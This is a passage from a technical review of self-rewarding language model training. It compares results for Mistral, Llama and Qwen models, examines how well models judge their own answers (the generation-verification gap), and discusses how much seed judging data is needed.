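The consistency method has by far the largest gain, 14.1 points, and no outside grader labels its pairs. But the method changes much more than the labels, so the gain alone does not show that the lightly tuned model could already label pairs better than a dedicated reward model.

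It has the model compare two answers under two sets of grading instructions, and also computes the implied reward. When these signals differ, a penalty trains the model to make them consistent. DPO then uses only the pairs on which all the signals match. The penalty improves the labels, but it also trains the model's writing directly, because it adjusts the implied reward, which is computed from the model's output probabilities.

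The seed judging data also differs, consisting of side-by-side comparisons instead of scores. The researchers made these comparisons from 500 Open Assistant pairs. A length penalty applies in the third round. One of the two sets of grading instructions comes from AlpacaEval, the benchmark on which the method does so well. Practising with these instructions may teach the model which answers the benchmark's evaluator rates highly, and this could account for part of the gain. The rise in MT-Bench score from 5.39 to 6.18 suggests that it isn't the whole explanation.

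The researchers removed the components one at a time, but only in the third round. Starting from M2, which scored 18.49%, the full method reached 24.92%. It reached 22.69% without the consistency penalty, 22.43% without the restriction to agreed pairs, and 23.84% with a single set of grading instructions. Every version kept at least 60% of the round's gain, so no single component accounts for the gain. Because M2 had already been through two rounds of the full method, the test is a weak guide to what any component contributes from the beginning.

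The researchers report no run with an external reward model for the Instruct model, so the evidence that judging held it back is less direct. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) at least shows that such models can improve. DPO on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, raised the length-controlled win rate of an earlier Mistral-7B-Instruct from 27.70% to 36.47%. For a model tuned from the base version, the rate rose from 5.47% to 11.89%. HelpSteer2 supplies answers as well as labels, so some of the gain may come from training on better answers.

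The consistency method also worked on the Instruct model, raising its length-controlled win rate from 22.06% to 35.02%. Its answers grew to 2,161 characters, compared with 2,871 under self-judging. The lightly tuned model gained 14.1 points under the consistency method, close to the Instruct model's 13.0, so its weaker start didn't reduce the improvement. It still finished 10 points behind, at about the level where the Instruct model had begun.

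## Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which reported the Mistral results of February 2025, suggests that self-rewarding training may do less for weaker starting models. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) had made the stronger claim that models of around 7 billion parameters can't follow grading instructions well enough to label their own answers, so prompted grading may only work for much larger models. But three months before *CREAM* was published, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had gained 10 points from that kind of grading. Some small Llama models do get worse during self-rewarding training, but their size doesn't explain which ones.

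### Llama 2 declined and Llama 3 barely changed

Wang and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They apparently used the instruction-tuned versions, since they describe a separate run on a Llama 3 base model. They trained each model on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples to get M1, with no seed data for judging. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each of about 9,600 prompts. Most prompts came from the training sets of five tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (science questions), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K. The researchers then measured accuracy on held-out questions from the same tests.

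In their main version, the model ranks answers by the DPO-implied reward rather than being prompted to grade them. The reward here is the amount by which all training since M0 has raised an answer's log probability. For comparison, the researchers took labels from InternLM2, an external reward model, and improved them with the tests' correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests.

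| Model and source of labels | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, implied reward | 49.25% | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama 2 7B, implied reward with correction | 49.25% | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama 2 7B, outside labels | 49.25% | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama 3 8B, implied reward | 79.85% | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3 8B, implied reward with correction | 79.85% | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
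| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 79.85% | 80.24% | 77.62% | 77.17% |
| Llama 3 8B, outside labels | 79.85% | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

Llama 2 lost about 9 points in two rounds. On ARC-Easy alone, it fell from 60.4% to 46.6%. Llama 3 rose by less than a point and then fell slightly. Those changes could easily be chance, but three further rounds lowered its score to 68.59%.

Llama 2 gained 10 points with outside labels. Its answers were evidently varied enough to learn from, and its own labels were the problem, as they seem to have been for the lightly tuned Mistral model. The comparison favors the outside labels, however, because they were based on the correct answers to the training questions.

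The implied reward is an odd way to judge answers on this task, at least in the first round. The only training between M0 and M1 was on Open Assistant conversations, so the reward measures how much training on them raised an answer's probability. That may depend more on whether an answer sounds like Open Assistant than on whether it picks the right option. Prompted grading did no better, lowering Llama 3's average by about 3 points, but this judge had no example gradings to learn from.

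### Doubtful labels treated as certain

Wang and colleagues blame overconfident labelling. When two answers are about equally good, the model still has to label one as better, and DPO trains on that label as if it were certain. The next model learns this arbitrary preference and applies it when labelling the next round's answers.

Their correction, also called CREAM, has the current model and the previous one rank the same answers. It converts their average agreement into a number C, which is 1 if the two rankings always match and 0 if they are always opposite. The new loss is

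$$\text{loss} = C \times \text{DPO loss} + (1 - C) \times \text{DPO loss with the two answers swapped}$$

Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the model towards 100% confidence that the higher-ranked answer is better. Under this loss, the ideal confidence is C, so the model should have no preference when C is 0.5.

With the correction, Llama 2 ended about 1 point above M1 instead of 9 below, and Llama 3 gained 3 points. Most of Llama 2's recovery didn't depend on measuring agreement, however. Setting C to a fixed value by hand brought it to 49.95%, and a simple penalty on large differences between the two answers' probability changes brought it to 48.08%. Both of these gentler forms of training prevented the collapse, which supports the idea that the labels were bad, but not that agreement between rounds identifies the good ones.

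The first-round value of C, 0.39, raises another doubt. A value below 0.5 puts more weight on the swapped label than on the original, so the loss pushes the model towards the answer it ranked lower. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the value acceptable. Part of the disagreement between M0's and M1's rankings comes from how they are calculated. M0 has no implied reward of its own, so the researchers rank its answers by plain probability, while M1's implied reward subtracts M0's log probability. An answer with a high probability under M0 therefore tends to score low under M1.

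Llama 3 still gained 1.5 points in that round, twice as much as when it trained on its unaltered labels. If the training followed the published algorithm, the simplest explanation is that the first-round labels had little relation to which answers were correct.

### Ten points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report the more successful experiment in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Their method, in which the model also grades its own gradings, reached a length-controlled win rate of 39.4%. They compared it with ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting point, and this baseline is better evidence on whether a small model can benefit from the original loop.

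"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the seed judging data from Yuan and colleagues. It used no seed instruction data because Meta had already trained the model to follow instructions. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 new prompts and graded every answer eleven times. Each answer's score was the average of its grades.

| | Original | After judging data | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
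|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 22.92% | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Average length in characters | 1,899 | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| MT-Bench | 8.12 | 7.94 | 7.91 | 7.89 | 7.98 | 8.03 |

The loop accounted for 10.0 points of the 12.6-point rise, and the judging data accounted for the other 2.6. The judging data's contribution may be smaller, because the original model scored 24.57% in the researchers' own evaluation, which is higher than the starting score used to calculate the rise.

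The results on other benchmarks are less encouraging. The loop raised the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, by about 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each score. The MT-Bench score never returned to its original level. Its second-turn score fell, probably because all the training prompts were single-turn. The researchers' plot of the prompts shows that the training set resembles AlpacaEval's prompts more than Arena-Hard's, so the AlpacaEval result may be a best case.

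Wu and colleagues describe this baseline as having length control, but their training details show that it used their length rule only in the fourth round. The rule treats answers with scores close to the top as equally good and picks the shortest, then picks the longest from those close to the bottom. In the first round they only dropped pairs whose better answer exceeded 2,500 characters, and in the second and third they did nothing about length. The second and third rounds produced most of the gain, and the rule can't explain why answers didn't grow during them. Without the rule, the fourth round would still have ended at 34.68%.

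So length control can't be the main reason this model succeeded while Mistral-7B-Instruct mostly learned to write longer answers. Perhaps length had less effect on the Llama judge's scores. The researchers also trained for ten epochs in each round but kept a checkpoint from an earlier epoch (the first or second in later rounds), which may have stopped the answers from getting longer.

### Picking the best and worst of seven

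This model was about as accurate as random guessing when it judged ordinary pairs of answers. Wu and colleagues collected 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on which GPT-4 had a consistent preference. After fine-tuning on the judging data, the model agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of them, counting each of its ties as half an agreement. With only 170 pairs, the true figure could be several points higher.

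The loop, however, trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven answers, which should differ more in quality than ordinary pairs do. When the model picked those two itself, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 73.5% of the time, excluding ties. That is a net signal (2p − 1) of 0.47, compared with 0.03 for ordinary pairs. Agreement fell to about 60% after the first two rounds and rose to 78.4% after the fourth.

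This makes the Mistral judges' RewardBench scores of 50% and 60% look less decisive, because those scores came from pairs that someone else had chosen. The Mistral models also chose from only four answers. However, Wu and colleagues measured agreement with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, using a prompt adapted from AlpacaEval, which also scores models with GPT-4 Turbo. A judge whose preferences match GPT-4 Turbo's will appear accurate and also produce high win rates, whether or not people would agree.

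Outside graders weren't reliably better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct grading its own answers. When the researchers took first-round labels from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, the win rate was only 24.63%, and they suspect that the reward model favoured long answers. Self-play preference optimization, a similar iterative method, used a reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data and gained 15.9 points from the same starting model, reaching 38.77%. The loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own grades gained 10.0 points, or 12.6 if the judging data is included.

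### Lightly tuned models in 2025

Later runs help show whether Meta's instruction tuning was necessary. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds as a baseline for their method. They started from pretrained models and tuned them on 5,000 examples from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. They also supplied 1,871 gradings by GPT-4o, keeping only those that matched UltraFeedback's ratings. They describe those ratings as human, but GPT-4 produced them.

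| Length-controlled win rate | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99% | 3.93% | 2.74% | 2.57% | 3.37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45% | 19.82% | 21.66% | 20.24% | 21.53% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72% | 17.98% | 18.97% | 26.15% | 25.48% |

Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.2 points, about as much as Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained from its training loop, though the comparison is loose because GPT-4o evaluated Llama 3.1 8B. The model's answers became 42% longer, but its length-controlled win rate more than doubled, and its MT-Bench score rose from 4.81 to 5.66.

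The 3B model did not improve. Small changes are hard to detect at a win rate of 3%, but its MT-Bench score didn't change either. It had the same seed data as the 8B model, so good example gradings weren't enough for it to improve.

Mistral 7B doubled its win rate in the later run, whereas the lightly tuned Mistral of February 2025 ended where it began. The later run used seven answers per prompt instead of four, different prompts, and gradings from GPT-4o instead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Any of these could explain the difference, and neither study varied them one at a time. But starting from a lightly tuned 7B model did not make the earlier failure inevitable.

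Wang, Wang and colleagues also replaced Llama 3.1 8B's grades with those of AutoJ, an outside judge. The best length-controlled win rate was 20.95% with AutoJ's 6B version and 21.43% with its 13B version, at most 1.5 points higher than with self-grading. The 13B judge raised the plain win rate from 19.69% with self-grading to 28.94%, but most of that advantage disappears after controlling for length.

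### Which differences could matter

The four main Llama runs differ in nearly everything.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2024 | October 2024 | July 2024 | August 2025 |
| Pretraining text, in tokens | About 2 trillion | Over 15 trillion | Over 15 trillion | Over 15 trillion |
| Preference training by Meta | Apparently yes | Apparently yes | Yes | No |
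| Seed instruction examples | About 3,400 | About 3,400 | None | 5,000 |
| Seed judging data | None | None | From the 70B experiment | 1,871 gradings by GPT-4o |
| Source of labels | Implied reward | Implied reward | Prompted judge | Prompted judge |
| Length control | None | None | Rounds 1 and 4 | None |
| Measure | Accuracy on five tests | Accuracy on five tests | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2 |
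| Change during the loop | −9.3 points | +0.5 points | +10.0 points | +11.2 points |

*CREAM* offers the cleanest comparison because its two models went through the same loop with the same data and differ only in their generation of Llama. Meta trained Llama 3 on over seven times as much text as Llama 2 and also changed its instruction and preference training, so this pair can't show which change mattered. The number of parameters clearly mattered less, since Llama 2 13B, nearly twice the size of the 7B model, also fell, from 55.4% to 49.3%. Pretraining compute is probably a better measure of a starting model than its size.

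*CREAM* includes a run from the Llama 3 8B base model that might have isolated the effect of pretraining. After light tuning, the model's score rose from 34.5% to 35.6% over two rounds. But it initially scored only 26.5% on SIQA, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so the run provides no evidence about its judgement.

Preference training by the developer doesn't seem to be necessary, since Llama 3.1 8B improved without it. Wang, He and colleagues defend their choice of tuned models by noting that the original experiment began with Llama 2-Chat 70B, but that model only wrote the prompts. However, Llama 3.1 8B learned from answers that GPT-4 had rated highly and from GPT-4o's gradings, so it still received some of a stronger model's preferences.

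The two Llama 3 results, half a point in one study and 10 in the other, may differ mostly because the studies used different measures. In the 2025 runs, which used both kinds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate rose by 11.2 points, while its accuracy rose by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on ARC-Challenge. Self-rewarding changes how a model presents its answers far more than whether they are correct, and exact-match tests hardly measure presentation.

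That can't explain why Llama 2 7B lost 9 points. It had weaker pretraining, no example gradings and an implied reward that was only weakly related to correctness, and any one of these might have caused the drop. Repeating the training with the seed judging data and a prompted judge would show whether its labels could be fixed.

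## Which base models can pick out their own better answers

To measure how well a model tells its better answers from its worse ones, researchers can sample many answers from it, have it grade them, and check whether the answers with high grades are better. This doesn't require running the self-rewarding loop. Song, Zhang and colleagues did this for 21 base models in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They avoided instruction-tuned models in their main experiments, so the results mostly reflect what each model learned in pretraining.

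### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues call their measure the generation-verification gap. It is the rise in average answer quality when a judge's grades decide which answers to keep:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f)$$

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the judge, and J is the average quality of the answers, which on a maths test is the share that are correct. f's answers, each weighted by its grade from g, are written f[w_g]. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. When a model grades itself, f and g are the same model.

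Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and four of them are right, so J(f) is 40%. Three different judges might filter them like this:

| Answers the judge passes | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 2 wrong | 67% | +27 points | 44% |
| 2 right, 3 wrong | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 right, 3 wrong | 25% | −15 points | −25% |

The judge that passes two right answers and three wrong ones has passed half of each kind, which is what random guessing would do on average. The judge with the negative gap is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one.

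The relative gap is the gap divided by the room left for improvement, which is 60 points in this example. Song and colleagues introduced it because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

Two judges can be equally accurate and still have very different gaps. Suppose a model writes ten answers, four of them right. A judge that passes all four right answers and three wrong ones gives seven correct verdicts. About 57% of the answers it passes are right, compared with 40% of all ten, so its gap is 17 points. A judge that passes one right answer and rejects the other nine also gives seven correct verdicts, but its gap is 60 points. Passing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the wrong answer goes into the training data, whereas the model can always write more answers to replace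 the one rejected.

### Results on school maths

Song and colleagues tested the models mainly on GSM8K, with 1,320 questions, and also on the 5,000 test questions of MATH, a harder set. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and graded each answer once. The prompts included four worked examples, which gave the base models a little help with the expected format.

The researchers compared three ways of grading. In multiple-choice grading, an answer's score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In written grading, the model writes a short justification, then gives either a pass-or-fail verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance. The written 1-to-10 score is closest to the grading in the original self-rewarding experiment.

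With written scores and a pass mark of 8, every model except Qwen-1.5 0.5B had a positive gap on GSM8K, but the largest was only 3.6 points. The gaps may have been small partly because the models gave too many high scores. The most common score was 10, so a pass mark of 8 probably removed few answers. The untrained Llama 2 70B judge had a similar problem, giving most answers a 4 out of 5.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves. They write that the gap is zero or negative under nearly all grading methods for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B. Their results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which had a negative gap in six of eight grading set-ups. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of the eight, reaching 4.6 points with multiple-choice grading. The gap for Llama 2 7B ranged from 0 to 2.3 points.

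The conclusion is better supported for written grading alone. None of the three models had a gap above 0.75 points when grading in writing, whether they gave scores or pass-or-fail verdicts. A self-rewarding loop that used written grades would have had very little signal to learn from on these questions. But Llama 2 7B gained 2.2 points when it kept the top fifth of its answers by multiple-choice score, so the model had some useful information about its answers that its written grades didn't capture.

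For other models, multiple-choice grading worked much worse than written scoring. Keeping the top fifth of Qwen-1.5 14B's answers by multiple-choice grade lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while selecting by written score raised it by 1.7. A model's apparent ability to judge its own answers can therefore depend on how researchers ask for its grades.

Combining two grading methods sometimes worked better than using either one alone. Qwen-2 1.5B had a gap of 5.3 points with multiple-choice grading, 2.8 with written scores, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both. The two methods' grades were only weakly correlated, so they probably made different mistakes.

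### Why parameter count misleads

The absolute gap doesn't grow steadily as models get stronger. With written scores, the gap was 2.8 points for Qwen-2 1.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen-2 72B. But the 72B model already answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 49% for the 1.5B model, and the 72B model's relative gap was larger, at 14.3% versus 10.0%.

For written scores, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of compute, with a different slope for each model family. Their GSM8K figures mostly fit this, as the relative gap rises with model size in all six families they tabulate, except for one dip at Qwen-1.5 7B.

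Within a family, more parameters usually mean more compute, so these results alone can't show which of the two matters. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 helps to separate them. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, therefore took 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8 × 10²² operations. The Llama 3 estimates use 15 trillion tokens.

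| Base model | Estimated compute | GSM8K accuracy | Relative gap, pass or fail | Relative gap, written scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 × 10²² | 11.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 21.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10²³ | 45.7% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 × 10²³ | 48.4% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 × 10²⁴ | 74.2% | 19.1% | 13.2% |

Llama 3 8B has about as many parameters as Llama 2 7B but was trained with nearly nine times the compute, and its relative gap is at least 15 times as large. Its relative gap is also much larger than that of Llama 2 13B, which has more parameters. It is closest in compute and accuracy to Llama 2 70B, the model that improved in the first self-rewarding experiment.

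However, compute doesn't fully explain the relative gap, which was up to twice as large for Llama 2 70B as for Llama 3 8B at nearly the same estimated compute. Meta's training data also differed between the two generations.

Ranking these five models by accuracy on the task gives the same order as ranking them by compute, and accuracy is much easier to measure. Qwen-2 7B answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and had a relative gap of 13.7% with written scores. Both figures are slightly higher than those of Llama 3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. A developer choosing a starting model could probably learn more from each model's accuracy on the kind of problem it will train on than from its size.

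Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then take the mean, which may inflate the results for strong models. If 127 of 128 answers to a question are right and the judge rejects the single wrong one, the relative gap for that question is 100%, although accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point. Strong models have more of these nearly solved questions. Dividing each Llama model's average gap by its average shortfall gives lower figures, such as 7.7% instead of 13.8% for Llama 2 70B with pass-or-fail grading. But the five models stay in the same order, so the averaging doesn't create the trend.

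In a separate test with the Llama 2 and Qwen-2 families, Song and colleagues had one model grade another's answers. The gap grew with the judge's pretraining compute when the writer stayed the same, but shrank as the writer's compute increased when the judge stayed the same, presumably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When a model judges itself, a stronger starting model is therefore better at judging, but its answers are also harder to judge.

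### Trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. They tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of them correctly, but no model in any family had a gap above 0.8 points, and many gaps were negative. The reported results use only multiple-choice grading, which had also failed on maths for some models, so written grading might have done better.

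Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that a gap on factual questions does exist, but only while a model is still learning the fact. They fine-tuned eight instruction-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and for most the gap closed with further training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues saw no gap because the models in that study had already been trained on the facts in Natural Questions often enough.

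That explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, because a model that gets fewer than half of the questions right can't have learned most of the facts thoroughly. The two studies more likely disagree because they measured different things. Davidson and colleagues mainly had models assess answers that the researchers supplied, while Song and colleagues had them assess their own. A model might recognise a correct answer that it would never write, but self-rewarding training can't use this knowledge, because the correct answer never appears among the candidates.

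The difference also matters for much stronger models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right 50% of the time. When they gave it a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If half of its own answers were right and it judged them equally well, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy to 87%, a gain of 37 points. That estimate is probably far too optimistic, since a model that is wrong about a game is likely to accept its own wrong score.

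On 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, most models gained almost no accuracy from filtering their own answers, even though checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated numbers and changes to the original clues. Filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% for Qwen-2 72B and from 1.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it for Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size. Song and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained many checked maths solutions but few checked sudoku grids. If so, the benefit of a larger model depends partly on whether its training data included examples of the checking it has to do.

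None of these tests covers the open-ended requests used in most of the self-rewarding experiments so far. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from "aesthetic" ones, where a model recognises better writing that it can't produce. Aesthetic gaps are hard to measure because writing quality has no answer key. A model with little or no gap on maths might still recognise which of its answers is clearer or better organised. This would fit the finding that self-rewarding training changes presentation more than correctness.

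### Judging after instruction tuning

When Song and colleagues repeated part of their work with instruction-tuned models, the pattern was less clear. The relative gap didn't rise steadily with compute for Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K or for Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. For Qwen-1.5-Chat, even accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size. The trend did appear for Llama 2-Chat, but with only three models. They point out that some developers already include a form of self-improvement in instruction tuning, so there may be less left to gain.

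*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied tuned models in more depth, testing 37 base and tuned models on nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Models gained least when they judged their own answers and most when a model from another family judged them. More accurate models gained no more from judging themselves than less accurate ones did, and were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

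Lu and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, but both families gained less from judging their own answers after tuning. An instruction-tuned starting model may therefore write much better answers but learn less from its own grades, at least on problems with a definite answer.

One possible reason is that recent reasoning models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The families that used these phrases most gained the least from a separate check. This is only a correlation across four families, and a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

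Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their results seem to contradict the scaling trend, and note that Song and colleagues studied older models. The studies also use different measures. Song and colleagues found a trend only in the relative gap, while verifier gain is absolute, so a model that already solves most problems can show only a small gain.

Verifier gain can also overstate how useful a judge would be in a self-rewarding loop, because it pools answers to different questions. If a model always answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, a judge that accepts only the answers to the first has a verifier gain of 50 points, but it can't help the model choose between answers to either question. Each preference pair comes from a single prompt, so the useful signal for self-rewarding may be even smaller than Lu and colleagues' low figures suggest.

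Other evidence is more favourable to self-judging. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) finds that when a model picks from several of its own answers, its pick is typically better than the answers it ordinarily gives. So self-judging usually helps a little, though the gain can be close to zero for the strongest reasoning models.

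Parameter count is also a poor predictor of how well tuned models judge their own answers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were correct. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 67% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did so 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, although it is slightly larger and its developer trained it for reasoning. These comparisons are also between answers to different questions.

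Base models may score low partly because they are unfamiliar with the task. Lu and colleagues found the Llama 3 base models too weak to include in their comparison of base and tuned versions, and attribute the poor results to the question-and-answer format. In Song and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B answered 46% of GSM8K questions correctly with four examples in the prompt, and had a positive gap with written grading. A few examples can apparently reveal an ability that might otherwise be credited to instruction tuning.

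### Solving a problem but misjudging its answers

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, even though they should be able to compare those answers with their own solutions. The researchers gave several judge models pairs of answers from a public benchmark, and separately asked the same models to solve the problems. On problems they had solved correctly, the models chose the wrong answer between 15% and 35% of the time, depending on the model.

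When judging answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 34% of the time on a set of maths problems and 45% of the time on difficult science questions. Guessing would fail 50% of the time, so its ability to solve those science questions barely helped it judge answers to them. When Sun and colleagues supplied the correct answer in the prompt, all the judges reached about 95% accuracy. The judges could evidently compare answers with a known solution, but often didn't work out that solution while judging.

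Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve each problem before choosing an answer, rewarding it for both a good solution and a correct choice. Its average accuracy on four judging benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. The training used 20,000 labelled pairs and, for questions with no definite answer, an outside reward model, although they describe the method as self-evolving. The result shows that a model can improve its judging without copying a stronger model's gradings, but not that it can do so without outside labels.

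The pairs in these tests came from other models. A model judging its own answers may repeat its original mistake when it solves the problem first, which would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

### Why a gap is not a trained gain

The gap measures what filtering could achieve before any training takes place. For that improvement to carry over, the model has to learn to write answers as good as the filtered ones. Song and colleagues express this as

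$$J(f_{\text{new}}) - J(f) \geq \text{gap} - \varepsilon$$

where f_new is the model after training, and ε is the largest possible difference in average quality between its answers and the filtered ones. If training copies the filtered answers poorly, ε is large and the model may not improve at all, even with a good judge.

A trained model can also improve by more than the gap. In work by Song and colleagues, Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B did so in the first round of training on their own filtered GSM8K answers. The extra improvement came from learning the required answer format, because before training the test had marked some of their correct answers as wrong for their form. A base model could therefore appear to improve at maths under a judge that recognises the right format but not the right answer. An instruction-tuned model has probably learned such formats already, so comparing only the gains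 from the two starting points could make the base model look better at self-improvement.

The gap also leaves out the answers a judge rejects, whereas DPO trains on both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers. A judge that reliably spots terrible answers but can't tell good ones from excellent ones might have a small gap and still provide useful preference pairs.

Practice at judging may help a model write better answers even when nobody uses its grades to filter them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models in two ways, either only to answer problems or only to judge their own solutions. The two methods produced similar accuracy across six benchmarks, though judging practice worked better on all six for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training on example gradings had not improved Llama 2 70B's answers, but those gradings covered general requests.

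## How much seed judging data is needed and who supplies it

Researchers who give a self-rewarding model example gradings tend to use roughly 2,000. Llama 2 70B had 1,630, and the lightly tuned Mistral-7B in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* had 2,000. *CE-RM* (2026), which trains a separate reward model, starts from about 2,200 gradings by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Results vary much more than the number of gradings. In the 2025 Llama runs, the same 1,871 gradings preceded an 11-point gain for an 8B model and almost none for a 3B model.

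Example gradings can teach a model to follow the output format, such as ending with a score, and to use the whole scale instead of giving nearly every answer a 4. They can also show which answers people prefer and, if a stronger model wrote them, pass on knowledge that the starting model lacks.

A few seed examples might be enough to teach a model the judging format and how to use the scoring scale, neither of which adds an outside opinion about what makes an answer good. If the seed data also teaches outside preferences or a stronger model's knowledge, any gain that depends on them isn't pure self-improvement. When a stronger model wrote the seed data, part of the gain is distillation, or training one model on another's output.

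### Grading single steps of a maths solution

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, come closest to testing one recipe at two sizes. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, two base models that Alibaba built for mathematics. In their method, the model compares single steps of a solution, because a long solution is hard to score as a whole. They had no ready-made collection of step gradings to use as seed data, so they made one:

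1. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on PRM800k, a public set of human labels for steps in maths solutions. The resulting reward model estimates the probability that a step is good.
2. They ran a tree search, in which a model proposes several possible next steps at each point and continues from some of them. The reward model's best and worst candidates at the same point formed a pair.
3. OpenAI's o1 compared the two steps in each pair and explained its choice, once in each order. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the reward model.

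The seed judging data consisted of 4,679 gradings written by o1, 4,179 for training and 500 for a test set. Human judgement influenced the seed data only through a reward model. For the seed instruction data, o1 also divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps.

During the loop, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the other five. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a preference pair, and the one with the most wins becomes the next step of the solution. DPO then works as usual, except that it uses the probability of a single step given the problem and the earlier steps. The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 questions.

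| | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M1 to M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: maths, step grading | 36.1% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% | +4.4 |
| 7B: maths, ordinary self-rewarding | 36.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% | +1.2 |
| 7B: judge accuracy on steps | 57.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% | −0.6 |
| 72B: maths, step grading | 48.6% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% | +4.7 |
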